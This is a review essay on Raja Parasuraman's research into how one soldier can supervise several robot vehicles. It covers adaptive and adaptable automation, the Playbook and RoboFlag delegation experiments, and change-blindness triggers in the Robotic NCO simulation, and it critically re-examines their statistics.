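# Raja Parasuraman's research on one person supervising several robots and uninhabited vehicles

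## The problem of one operator and several robots, and the ideas available by 2006

Raja Parasuraman was a psychologist at George Mason University in Virginia who studied how people work with automated machines. In the 2000s, he and his co-workers began studying how one person could supervise several robot vehicles, in the air and on the ground, while doing another job. The US Army's plans had made this question urgent. The researchers thought that the machines' share of the work should change during a mission, and they tested the idea in laboratory simulations. Most of the theory behind those experiments came from aviation and predated the robots.

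### The Army's problem

The Army's Future Combat Systems plan was to equip brigades with many uninhabited vehicles (UVs), some that would fly (UAVs) and some that would drive (UGVs). Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Human-Robot Interface* that it was the first Army programme to give such vehicles a significant place in the force. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) explained in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that control of the robots would pass from a few trained specialists to many soldiers who already had to answer radios and look after their own security. In the extreme case, they would be on the move and under fire.

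An early Army trial with an armed reconnaissance vehicle gave a rough idea of how many robots one soldier could manage. Chen and colleagues report that a soldier could handle several UGVs in calm conditions but only one during an attack. This limit is a problem for planners because an attack is when a unit can least spare a soldier for each robot.

In 2004 the US Army Research Laboratory and the Army's tank and automotive research centre set up a research programme on soldiers and robots. It brought Michael Barnes and Keryl Cosenzo of the laboratory together with Parasuraman and his colleague Ewart de Visser at George Mason to work on this problem. Barnes helped to manage the programme, and George Mason's part was to study automation that switches on when the operator needs it. Tierney, Protzman and Samples (2005), in *Human-Robot Teaming*, trace the programme to a 2002 study by the Army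 Science Board, which had found no existing programme that dealt systematically with how people and complex unmanned systems interact, and feared accidents on the scale of Three Mile Island. The engineers wanted a single interface that would work on anything from a vehicle's crew station to a handheld device. The National Academies' *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) described this line of work as still at an early stage.

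One experiment from the programme shows why giving a soldier more robots might achieve little. Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008), in *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions*, had operators scout routes with a semi-autonomous UAV, a semi-autonomous UGV, a remotely driven UGV, and all three together. With all three, operators found no more targets than with the UAV or semi-autonomous UGV alone, and they finished within the allotted time less often. Detection was worst with the remotely driven UGV alone, probably because driving it took so much attention. Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues (2008), in *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, add that operators with three vehicles tended to rely on one. They chose the UAV over the semi-autonomous UGV by three to one, although they had found targets equally well with both.

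The operators found about as many targets with three vehicles as with one, but they took longer. Because one of the three needed hands-on driving, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of having three vehicles from the effect of having that one.

Later experiments in the same series also had operators act as gunners, looking for targets near their own vehicle while they dealt with a robot. Barnes and colleagues report that gunnery got worse almost linearly as the robot task got harder. When operators steered the robot by hand, they found more targets through its camera than when it followed waypoints, but they missed threats close to themselves. A measure of how well someone runs a robot can therefore improve while the soldier's main job suffers, which is a good reason to distrust any experiment that reports only robot performance.

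Other researchers were trying to calculate how many robots one person could handle. Olsen and Wood (2004) estimated the number from how long a robot stays active and how long the operator must spend interacting with it. A robot that runs for a long time on a short instruction leaves the operator free to attend to others. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviews the simulations that tested this. With 18 robots available for a search task, the operator could run as many as nine of the most autonomous kind in fairly open surroundings, but five in cluttered ones. The paper also describes an inspection experiment by Trouvain and Wolf (2002) in which people completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. Going from two robots to four also more than doubled the average time a robot waited for the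 operator. There is therefore no single answer to the Army's question, and the right number may change within a mission.

### Supervision, workload and awareness

The engineer Thomas Sheridan provided the basic description of the operator's job as *supervisory control*, in which a person directs a machine through a computer and the machine carries out the work itself. The person plans, instructs, watches, steps in when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. Most of this involves no visible action, which later made it hard for observers to tell whether a supervisor was coping.

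Two further terms recur throughout Parasuraman's robot research. *Mental workload* is the effort a person puts into a task. It differs from task load, which is the demands the task imposes. If an experimenter doubles the number of radio messages for everyone, a practised operator may hardly notice while a novice is overwhelmed. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on. Mica Endsley's definition (1995), which Parasuraman and his colleagues adopted, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might see an enemy icon on the map, understand that it threatens the UGV, and foresee that the planned route will take the UGV past it.

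Automation should reduce workload, and often does, but it can also reduce the operator's awareness of the situation. A person who no longer handles the information may lose track of what is happening, and may also stop checking the automation. If the automation then fails, the person has to take over a task that they have not been following and may not have practised for months.

### What to automate, and how far

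In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model for thinking about this trade-off. It splits a task into four stages, which roughly follow the steps by which a person handles information, so that designers can decide separately how much of each stage the machine should do. Designers had previously tended to ask simply whether to automate a task. The robot examples in the table are illustrations, and the last column follows Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's account of THAAD, the US Army's system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

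| Stage | Illustration with a scouting robot | Automation in THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pointing the camera and collecting images | Relatively high |
| Analysing information | Marking a shape as a possible tank | Relatively high |
| Deciding | Picking the route to take | Relatively high |
| Acting | Driving the route | Low |

The model rates the amount of automation on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator.

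Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo used the model to derive a design rule for robot supervision. Designers can automate the first two stages, the information work, to a very high level, but should automate decisions only moderately unless they can guarantee that the aid is completely reliable, which they rarely can. "Moderately" here means that the person takes part in reaching the decision and makes the final choice, so automation presumably stops at level 5 on the ten-step scale. The reasoning is that an operator who gets a recommendation can simply follow it, while one who gets well-organised information still has to weigh the options and so may notice a problem. Later experiments with unreliable aids gave this some support.

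THAAD is an odd example to use alongside the rule, because it automates decisions heavily in a lethal task and relies on human control of the final action to keep a person in charge. It does show that one system can have different levels of automation at different stages. Whether human control of the final action is enough depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine. The model helps a designer locate that problem, but the stages and levels alone do not resolve it.

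### Fixed help and help that varies

Everything so far concerns a choice the designer makes once. In *static automation*, that choice stays fixed however the operator is doing. In *adaptive automation*, the system switches help on or off during the task, according to events or the operator's state. In *adaptable automation*, the operator switches it on or off.

William Rouse had already proposed in the 1970s that the help automation gives pilots should vary with their workload. He recalled that pilots' first comments "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". The hope was that pilots would fly by hand when their workload was moderate, to stay involved and in practice, and hand tasks over to the automation when the workload peaked.

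Adaptive and adaptable systems have different drawbacks. In an adaptive system, the automation decides, so the operator may not know what it will do next. Charles Billings and David Woods raised this objection in 1994. It is a serious one, because surprising automation could reduce the awareness it was meant to protect. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cited several simulation studies with contrary results, but conceded that these results might not hold in practice. They also expected skilled operators to resent a computer that told them when they needed help. In an adaptable system, the operator decides, which leads to fewer surprises, but deciding what to delegate adds work when the operator is busiest. Parasuraman's group tried both approaches, starting with robot teams whose operators chose how much to delegate.

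### Five ways to trigger help

An adaptive system needs a trigger, which is a rule or measurement that determines when it steps in. The main early account of triggers came from a US Navy project on fighter cockpits, on which Barnes was already working with Parasuraman. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) described four kinds of trigger and mentioned that they could be combined. Parasuraman and Barnes later counted combinations as a fifth kind.

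The simplest trigger is a critical event. For example, when a pilot begins a particular attack manoeuvre, the aircraft takes over all its own defensive measures. The crew can set such rules before the mission to match current tactics, and the system needs no sensors on the pilot. The Navy's Aegis air defence system already worked this way. In one mode, it prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a set range, and a person pressed the fire button. But such a rule takes effect whether or not the operator needs help. It also covers only events that someone foresaw, and several rules together may have effects that nobody intended.

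A second method measures how the operator is coping. Its great advantage is that it can allow for differences between people. Help designed around the average pilot gets in the way of a very good one, who has capacity to spare. Parasuraman and colleagues said the measurement must pick up moment-to-moment changes and show which mental capacity is under strain. A pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still be able to listen, so help based on a crude measure of overload would take away work that the pilot could do. In their papers, the method changed from measuring workload in 1992, with performance as one possible sign of it, to measuring performance itself by 2007. The later version is easier to build, but a person can perform well at great effort, or badly for reasons unrelated to overload. Trouble is also slow to show up in performance. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the delay at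 anything from tens of seconds to many minutes, and noted that an extra test task gives a busy soldier one more thing to do. Their own experiments would use missed changes on a map as the sign of trouble.

Physiological measures such as brain activity, heart rate and pupil size avoid part of that delay. They suit supervisors well because they give a continuous signal even when the operator presses no buttons. But the signal is hard to interpret. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any setting, whereas the size of a brain wave means little unless you know the exact recording conditions. In 1992 the equipment was also expensive and unproven in a noisy cockpit, and pilots were unlikely to welcome it. Fifteen years later, it was still unclear whether the equipment was fit for rough field use.

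The fourth option is to predict overload from a model of the operator. One model that Parasuraman and colleagues discussed treats the pilot as handling subsystem events one at a time from a queue. Controlling the aircraft can take priority over the waiting events. If the model predicts that the queue will grow too long at some point in the flight, the system can bring in help then. Designers can make these predictions in advance, without live measurement. But the predictions are only as good as the theory behind them, and a simple model treats all operators alike. In combat, an enemy will also try to do things the model does not predict.

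Hybrids combine these methods. For example, a critical event might switch on help only if a measurement also shows that the operator is under strain. The 1992 discussion has one sentence on hybrids, which expresses the hope that the strengths of one method will make up for the weaknesses of another. That is plausible, but someone has to decide what happens when the methods disagree.

### Early evidence that timing matters

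These ideas had little data behind them at first. Parasuraman and colleagues admitted in 1992 that design guidelines came mostly from "armchair" analysis. In Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), Parasuraman cited a 1997 experiment by Brian Hilburn, himself and others as evidence that adaptive help can correct an uneven workload.

Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a Descent Advisor, software that works out the best descent path for an aircraft. It was always available in the static condition, but in the adaptive condition it came on only when traffic density passed a threshold. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the controllers' workload, as judged by their pupils and heart-rate variability, was significantly better when the aid came on in heavy traffic than when it was available throughout or only in light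 traffic.

So the controllers were better off with less help, provided it came at the right time. It is not obvious why constant help was worse, since the aid was on during heavy traffic in both arrangements. Perhaps using an aid always takes some effort, which is worthwhile only in heavy traffic. Earl Wiener had made a related complaint about airliner cockpits in 1988. He said that "clumsy" automation helped when the crew had little to do, but needed reprogramming in the last minutes before landing, when they had no time for it.

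The result supports only part of the theory. The reported benefit was lower workload, not better handling of the traffic. Traffic also triggered the aid, so it did not respond to the state of the individual controller. In an experiment by David Kaber and Jennifer Riley (1999), the computer help came closer to doing so because it depended on how people performed on a side task. Their performance on the main task, acquiring targets, improved. Neither experiment put anyone in charge of a team of robots.

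## Letting the operator decide what to automate: the robot-team experiments from 2003

Parasuraman's group took its method of adaptable automation from Christopher Miller of Smart Information Flow Technologies. He had been designing software that lets a person delegate work to machines much as a manager delegates to staff.

### Calling a play

Miller points out in *Delegation Architectures* that people have delegated work to other independent agents, namely other people, for thousands of years. A manager with a capable subordinate can state only a goal or spell out every step, and stays responsible for the outcome either way. Miller wanted operators to have the same flexibility with robots, so that they could state a goal, give a plan, rule things out, require certain steps, or set priorities for situations that nobody can foresee. This requires the person and machine to share a model of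 the tasks, including which smaller tasks make up each larger one.

Playbook is Miller's interface for delegating in this way. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players, who have learnt it, fill in the details. One prototype was for planning missions with uninhabited combat aircraft. The operator picks one of three missions, such as "airfield denial". The software already holds an outline of the mission: fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps with a strike on the air defences first. The operator adds a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point, and can then leave the rest to an automatic planner. As few as five selections produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who wants more control can open the flying-in phase, choose between formation and dispersed flight, and specify details down to individual manoeuvres. If the target is beyond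 the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports that it cannot produce a plan.

So the operator decides how much effort to spend on each order and how much control to keep. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes a much later control station, IMPACT, whose operators still call plays to carry out base-defence tasks.

### An attack in RoboFlag

The researchers tested delegation with RoboFlag, a capture-the-flag game from Cornell University, because they needed a task in which one person runs a team of robots against an opponent who interferes. Campbell, D'Andrea and colleagues present the game in *Experimental Demonstrations of Semi-Autonomous Control* as a testbed for robots that cooperate with only partial human control. Each side has a team of robots and a flag. To win, a side has to send a robot into enemy territory to take the flag and bring it home, while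 its other robots keep the opponent from doing the same.

Suppose an operator with four robots wants to send two of them for the flag. With waypoint control, she selects the first robot and marks points on the map that lead it across the border and around a defender, then does the same for the second. If the defender moves into the first robot's path, she has to redraw the route, perhaps while an enemy robot is already heading for her own flag.

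With a play, the operator selects both robots and gives one command to attack. The robots work out their own movements, so she can turn to the defence. But the play has a fixed repertoire, which may not suit what this opponent is doing. If she can also use waypoints, she can leave one robot to the play and steer the other through a gap she has noticed.

RoboFlag operators had only a simple form of Playbook, so the experiments tested the choice between plays and waypoints. The results provide less evidence about the planner and the layered task model in Miller's full design.

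### Three experiments and a limit at eight robots

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) reported three experiments with teams of up to eight robots. In the first, the opponent's stance varied unpredictably between attack and defence. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened mission times. An unpredictable opponent is a fair test of the interface, because an operator who could plan everything beforehand would have little need to change how the robots were working.

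The second experiment examined the mixture of controls. Operators did best when they could use both plays and waypoints as they saw fit. They also rated their workload slightly higher, perhaps because choosing between methods takes some effort.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested which kind of flexibility mattered. They built eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be, from a detailed movement to a whole behaviour, and in whether the operator could assign a play to a single robot or to several at once. People performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

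This is the paper's most important result for the Army's purposes, but it is hard to interpret. Perhaps operators with eight robots had no time to choose, so having a choice did not help them. But the opponent's team always matched the operator's in size, so it also doubled from four robots to eight. The experiment therefore cannot show whether flexibility stopped helping because operators had more robots to direct or because they faced more opponents. It also does not establish a general limit between four and eight robots, since a slower game or better plays might change that limit.

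Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's work. They used task-network modelling, which breaks a job into a chain of small steps, and Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the chain many times with random variation. The model's predictions closely followed the changes in workload that people had reported across the interfaces, though matching workload is easier than predicting who wins. A designer could use such a model to rule out an interface that creates too much work before recruiting anyone to test it.

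### The cost of changing from attack to defence

In 2006, Peter Squire, Gregory Trafton and Parasuraman studied how quickly an operator can change plans, again using RoboFlag. This speed matters when the enemy does something unexpected, and success rates and mission times do not measure it.

Switching cost, a measure from laboratory psychology, is the extra time people take to respond when they have just changed tasks instead of repeating one. In RoboFlag, the relevant change was between attacking and defending. For example, the switching cost would include any extra time an operator took to start an attack after defending, compared with starting one after attacking.

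Operators did react more slowly when they changed strategy, but the delay was smaller with a flexible delegation interface than with one that allowed only fixed automated behaviours. This goes against the idea that more automation makes an operator quicker to react. A fixed play is fast to call, but an operator with only fixed plays may have to work out which one comes closest to what she wants. RoboFlag is a game, though, so the finding needs repeating in more realistic missions.

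### Who should be in charge of the changes?

In all of these experiments the operator decided when to use automation. The system could decide instead, but Billings and Woods had objected that pilots might not be able to predict what such a system would do. A pilot would then have to keep track of the automation as well as the aircraft, which adds the kind of work that automation should remove.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued for delegation while accepting that it reduces surprises for the operator but adds work. Their argument depends on keeping that work manageable. Plays help because they let an operator under pressure give a short order and leave the details to the machine.

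The RoboFlag results fit this account fairly well, including the small rise in workload. But there was little evidence about the most important case, when the operator is already very busy. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the evidence preliminary and wanted tests under high workload and stress. They also suggested some arrangements between the two extremes. The system could ask permission before switching on an aid, or announce that it would do so unless the operator objected. Soldiers could set the rules before a mission. The system would act without asking only for safety and crew protection.

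Unpredictability also depends on how the system makes its decisions. Crystal Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger*, compared two adaptive systems in a US Air Force simulation. Both changed the level of automation according to how well the operator was performing, but one gave more weight to the more important tasks. People using the weighted version were significantly less surprised by what the automation did and tended to feel that the changes matched how they were actually doing, but overall performance did not differ significantly between the two systems. A better trigger can therefore reduce the problem that Billings and Woods described.

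### The Air Force comparison

Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared adaptive and adaptable automation in a 2012 experiment. Each participant supervised several simulated UAVs under both approaches. In the adaptive trials, the system changed the level of automation on an image-analysis task based on the participant's performance. In the adaptable trials, participants could change the level themselves at any time.

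Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that when participants controlled the level of automation themselves, they did slightly better on a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the better detection to delegation keeping people alert, and the longer times to the work of managing the automation. Both differences are in the direction that Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off predicts, but they are small, and a longer time on the images is only indirect evidence of higher workload.

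Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level of automation, which acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a medium level that needed their consent. The case for adaptable automation assumes that operators will choose a level that suits the situation. If they choose one that suits their temperament instead, they may be comfortable using a system that is poorly matched to the mission.

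Another result from the same laboratory raises doubts about letting the system decide when to change the level of automation. Earlier experiments there had found that automation that changed with the operator's performance worked better than fixed automation. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation*, asked whether the changes themselves might be keeping people attentive. The level changed with performance for one group and at set times for the other, and the two groups performed about equally well. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the performance-based group also had significantly more changes. Still, if changing the level on a timer works as well as basing it on the operator's performance, the argument for letting the system decide is much weaker.

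Too much flexibility can also cause trouble, no matter who controls it. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which operators first assigned tasks to UAVs and then re-routed the vehicles. Operators worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. With mixed levels, they seem to have lost track of what the machine was doing. An interface that lets people adjust each task separately makes such mixtures easy to create.

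### Consent or compulsion: a test with Army aviators

A US Army experiment comes closer to the arrangement in which the system asks permission. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. None of the tasks involved supervising robots.

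A model estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose too high, the system picked a task to automate, and when it fell too low, the system picked one to give back. With voluntary handoffs, the system suggested the change by turning a switch a different colour, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. Each aviator did a ten-minute session with each method under two displays, one plain and one with an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the system's thresholds.

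| Average result | Plain display, forced | Plain display, voluntary | Extra panel, forced | Extra panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception of the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Radio task score (higher is better) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Self-rated mental workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18 | 12 | 33 | 14 |

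The handoff method made a statistically significant difference to every measure in the table except workload. That exception doesn't fit the trade-off well, because considering each suggestion should have added to the aviators' workload. This may be because the aviators only had to accept or ignore the system's proposals, whereas the Air Force participants had to realise for themselves that a change would help.

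The gains in comprehension are large, but I would not take them entirely at face value.

One of the comprehension questions was about which tasks had been automated, and people who had made those choices themselves would naturally remember them. Perception, however, was worse when people chose which tasks to hand over, perhaps because deciding about the automation took attention away from the instruments.

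Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time watching tasks they had handed over. The aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The automation was designed to score only about 80 to 85 per cent on its tasks, so less watching could equally indicate complacency.

Their advice to combine voluntary handoffs with the plain display is less well supported. They say that the extra panel raised workload and weakened the aviators' ability to project what would happen next. Yet average projection scores were higher with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36), and multitasking efficiency was also better with the panel.

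The forced condition was also extreme, since a working system would normally let the pilot take a task back. The experiment supports asking the pilot first over taking control without letting the pilot refuse. It did not test the other compromise Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo had proposed, in which the system goes ahead unless the operator objects. That option may be more useful for a soldier who is too busy to answer.

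## Help switched on by missed changes: the reconnaissance experiments of 2007 to 2009

A soldier who is too busy to answer a prompt may also be too busy to notice that an enemy unit has moved on the map. Parasuraman's group based a trigger for automated help on this idea. Their software counted the map changes an operator noticed and took over identifying targets if the count was too low. Of the five kinds of trigger the group had listed, this is the one that measures performance.

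### Why people miss changes on a map

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a visible change, even a large one. A sudden change normally produces a flicker of movement that draws the eye. If something else flashes at the same moment, or the screen briefly goes blank, the viewer loses that signal and has to compare the new picture with a memory of the old one, which people do badly. In a common laboratory demonstration, two versions of a photograph alternate with a short blank between them, and viewers may need dozens of alternations to notice that an aeroplane's engine is missing from one version.

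Military maps create similar conditions, because windows keep opening and closing over them. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, tested 18 students on the Army's battle command display. The map never held more than two icons, one of which never changed. The students noticed every icon that appeared or disappeared and about 90 per cent of moves, although they missed more than a quarter of short moves near the edge of the map. They noticed only about half of the changes that occurred just as they finished another task and its last window closed.

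Paula Durlach found a larger effect in a 2004 experiment on icons that moved. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) report in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* that her participants detected 79 per cent of the moves when nothing else happened on the screen, but 37 per cent when a distraction such as a closing window coincided with the move. Changes on the map are also harder to notice when they happen together. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* reports that people noticed a change 79.6 per cent of the time when it occurred alone and 69.3 per cent of the time when two others occurred with it.

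Durlach and Chen suggested addressing missed changes directly, with a tool that tells operators what changed while they were busy. Parasuraman's group instead took missed changes as a sign that the operator had too much to do and needed help with another task. That inference is less direct, since a person may also miss a change because they were looking at another window when it happened.

### Four tasks on one screen

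The group tested the trigger in a simulation called Robotic NCO, named after the non-commissioned officer who might do such a job. The operator supervised one UAV and one UGV on a reconnaissance mission lasting about five minutes. Both vehicles followed routes that the experimenter had planned, and the operator had four tasks.

The UAV's sensors picked up possible targets, which appeared as white squares. For each one, the operator had to zoom in, look at the image and mark the target as enemy or unknown within six seconds, or it disappeared. Once identified, the target became an icon on the situation map.

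The UGV stopped seven times in each mission, and its status bar flashed until the operator dealt with the stop. Three stops were at places worth inspecting. The other four were at obstacles, where the operator had to look at a picture and decide whether the vehicle could drive over the obstacle or needed a new route. The researchers based this task on field observations of an experimental Army vehicle.

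The third task was responding to radio messages. Twenty call signs came up during the mission, and the operator had to acknowledge their own within five seconds and ignore the rest. The radio also carried four yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a particular sector, to measure situation awareness.

Finally, eight times in each mission, an icon that the operator had already identified jumped two grid squares across the map. Operators had to press the space bar when they noticed a jump, without saying which icon had moved. Four of the jumps came while the UGV's status bar was flashing and four while the operator was working on UAV targets.

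Operators also knew they would have to choose a safe route for a platoon at the end, so they had a reason to keep following the map. This makes the test more realistic than one in which the moving icons don't matter for anything else.

### The baseline experiment

The baseline experiment had no automation. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 26 each completed eight missions, with either 10 or 20 UAV targets and either an easy or a hard version of the radio task. They noticed 13.3 per cent of the jumps that coincided with a flashing status bar and 35.2 per cent of the others. Even without a flash, they did much worse than Durlach and Chen's students, who had an almost empty map and usually nothing else to do.

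To work as a trigger, the measure also has to vary with the operator's workload. It did for jumps without a flash, of which operators noticed 42.2 per cent with 10 UAV targets and 28.1 per cent with 20. For jumps during a flash, the number of targets made no difference, probably because operators were already missing nearly all of them. So only half of the events gave much information about workload.

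The radio task was an odder way to vary difficulty. The operator's own call signs made up 16 of the 20 in the easy version and only 4 in the hard version. Rare call signs are harder to listen for, and people took longer to acknowledge them, but the hard version also needed only a quarter as many key presses. That may be why operators identified UAV targets slightly faster in the hard version (1.48 seconds against 1.56), a result that Parasuraman and colleagues could not explain. This matters because they used the same task to set low and high task load in the main experiment.

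### How the trigger worked

The main experiment compared three conditions. In the manual condition, operators did everything themselves. In the static condition, automatic target recognition (ATR) took over identifying UAV targets halfway through the mission, however well the operator was performing. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point only if the operator was missing too many changes.

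Under the adaptive rule, the software decided once per mission whether to provide the ATR. During the first two and a half minutes, four icons jumped, and the software recorded how many the operator noticed. If the operator noticed fewer than half, a spoken and written message announced that the ATR was available, and it stayed on until the end of the mission. Otherwise, the operator carried on unaided.

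Four events are very few for judging an operator. Suppose an operator truly notices half of all changes, and each change is independent of the others. There are then 16 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. One has no hits and four have a single hit, so the operator scores 0 or 1 out of 4 about 31 per cent of the time (5 in 16) and gets help that the rule did not intend for them. An operator who truly notices only a quarter of changes scores at least 2 out of 4 about 26 per cent of the time, and so gets no help when the rule intended it.

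It is also unclear whether an operator who scored exactly two got help. Parasuraman and colleagues write in some places that help came when accuracy was below the threshold, which would exclude a score of two, and in others that operators avoided help by exceeding the threshold, which would include it. If a score of two did bring help, an operator who notices half of all changes on average would get the ATR 69 per cent of the time.

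The 50 per cent threshold was high in any case, since average accuracy in the baseline experiment ranged from 9.4 to 43.8 per cent across conditions. The researchers expected many operators to receive help, and more of them under high load, but nearly all operators received it.

### What the main experiment found

Sixteen new participants, aged 18 to 28, each completed 12 missions, two under each combination of condition and task load. Every mission had 20 UAV targets. During the first half, before any automation came on, the three conditions did not differ significantly in the number of changes participants noticed. The table gives averages for the second half, except for workload, which participants rated once at the end of each mission.

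| Average result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed (%) | 22.6 | 42.9 | 57.8 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly (%) | 29.7 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Time to acknowledge a call sign (seconds) | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| Self-rated mental workload (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Operators did clearly better at noticing map changes and answering awareness questions with both kinds of automation than under manual operation, and their workload was clearly lower. These gains would be expected from removing a demanding task. Half of the icon jumps came when operators would otherwise have been identifying UAV targets, so the ATR freed them to look at the map at those moments.

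Adaptive help also did significantly better than static help on noticing map changes, workload and the radio task. Of the four map changes in the second half of a mission, operators noticed about 2.3 with adaptive help and 1.7 with static help. Parasuraman and colleagues give this improvement as 54 per cent in their results and 34 per cent in their discussion, but their averages imply about 35 per cent.

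Durlach and Chen subtracted false alarms from their students' scores, but Parasuraman and colleagues report only the share of real changes that people noticed. This is a weakness because an operator with more free time could raise that share by pressing the space bar more readily.

The awareness results are less favourable to the adaptive condition. The difference between 58.2 and 65.6 per cent was not statistically significant. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, the group's earlier account, had described the awareness results as mirroring those for map changes. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that each mission had only two awareness questions after the ATR came on, which makes a small difference hard to detect.

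The manual score of 29.7 per cent on these questions is also odd. Guessing at yes-or-no questions should be right about half the time, so operators probably left many unanswered. Unaided operators in the baseline experiment answered about 67 per cent correctly over whole missions. Some of the apparent gain from automation may therefore come from an unusually poor manual result.

The researchers had also predicted that adaptive help would have a larger advantage under high load, but its advantage did not depend reliably on load. People noticed fewer changes overall with the hard radio task (27.2 per cent against 36.0), but the task made no significant difference to their ratings of their workload, so the experiment was a weak test of the prediction.

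### Was it the adapting that helped?

The usual explanation for results like these is that adaptive automation helps people when they need it and otherwise leaves them in control. Barnes and colleagues explained the experiment this way to an Army audience, writing that adaptive help keeps the operator in the loop, whereas full automation may make people complacent and inattentive.

The published design does not fit that explanation. In the adaptive condition, 16 people each completed two missions at each of two levels of load, for a total of 64 missions. The ATR stayed off for three people in their first low-load mission and for one person in the second. It came on in every high-load mission. So in the other 60 missions, operators got the same aid as in the static condition, at the same moment and for just as long.

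The other four missions cannot account for the difference. Even if those operators had noticed every change in the second half, they would have raised the adaptive average to less than 4 percentage points above the static one, and the gap was 15 points. Parasuraman and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the people who had gone unaided and got the same results. The adaptive average was therefore still higher when everyone in both conditions had received the ATR halfway through.

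The experiment did not test full automation either, since operators in the static condition also identified targets themselves for the first half of each mission. The 2007 account calls this condition "model-based", meaning that the designer predicts when operators will struggle and schedules help for that time. This is a reasonable comparison for a performance trigger, but it differs considerably from automation that runs throughout a mission. If working by hand for a while keeps operators in the loop, it should have done so equally in both conditions.

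The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 16 people, though it appeared in several measures and was highly significant for workload. Those measures came from the same people in the same missions, so they don't independently confirm one another. The difference may also have come from something the paper does not describe, such as the particular missions in each condition or what people knew about them. The paper gives no way to tell which explanation is right. The experiment is good evidence that automating target identification helped these operators, but poor evidence that basing the help on their performance made it more useful.

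### Did adaptive help level performance?

Three people went unaided in their first low-load adaptive mission. They had naturally noticed more changes in the first half than the 13 who then received the ATR, but in the second half the two groups no longer differed significantly. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that adaptive help had brought the weaker operators up to the level of the stronger ones, and that this would make a system's performance more stable.

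Some of this levelling would happen without any help, through *regression to the mean*. When operators are classed as strong or weak on only a few events, the strong group will include some who were lucky, and their scores will tend to fall the next time. Someone who notices 35 per cent of changes in the long run may catch three of the first four, but should catch only 1.4 of the next four on average. Operators who landed in the weak group through bad luck will tend to improve for the same reason.

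The ATR probably raised the scores of the 13, given how much it helped in general. But with only three people in the other group, a non-significant difference is very weak evidence that the two groups had become equal. A better check would be to divide operators by their first-half scores in the manual missions as well. If the gap between strong and weak operators also shrank there, where nobody had the aid, the size of that change would give an estimate of how much levelling comes from luck.

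Making the operators' performance more equal is not obviously a benefit either. If the ATR would also have helped the three stronger operators, withholding it narrowed the differences by holding them back. The argument for withholding it depends on automation having some harmful effect, such as complacency or loss of skill, that five-minute missions were unlikely to reveal.

### Changing the automation by the clock

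The US Air Force laboratory had a similar difficulty with its own performance-based system. Ruff and Calhoun describe a first experiment in which people supervised several UAVs while software tracked their performance on five kinds of task. The software raised or lowered the automation of image analysis based on that performance. Participants did better on the images and on some other tasks than with a fixed level of automation. They preferred the adaptive system and felt that it reduced their workload.

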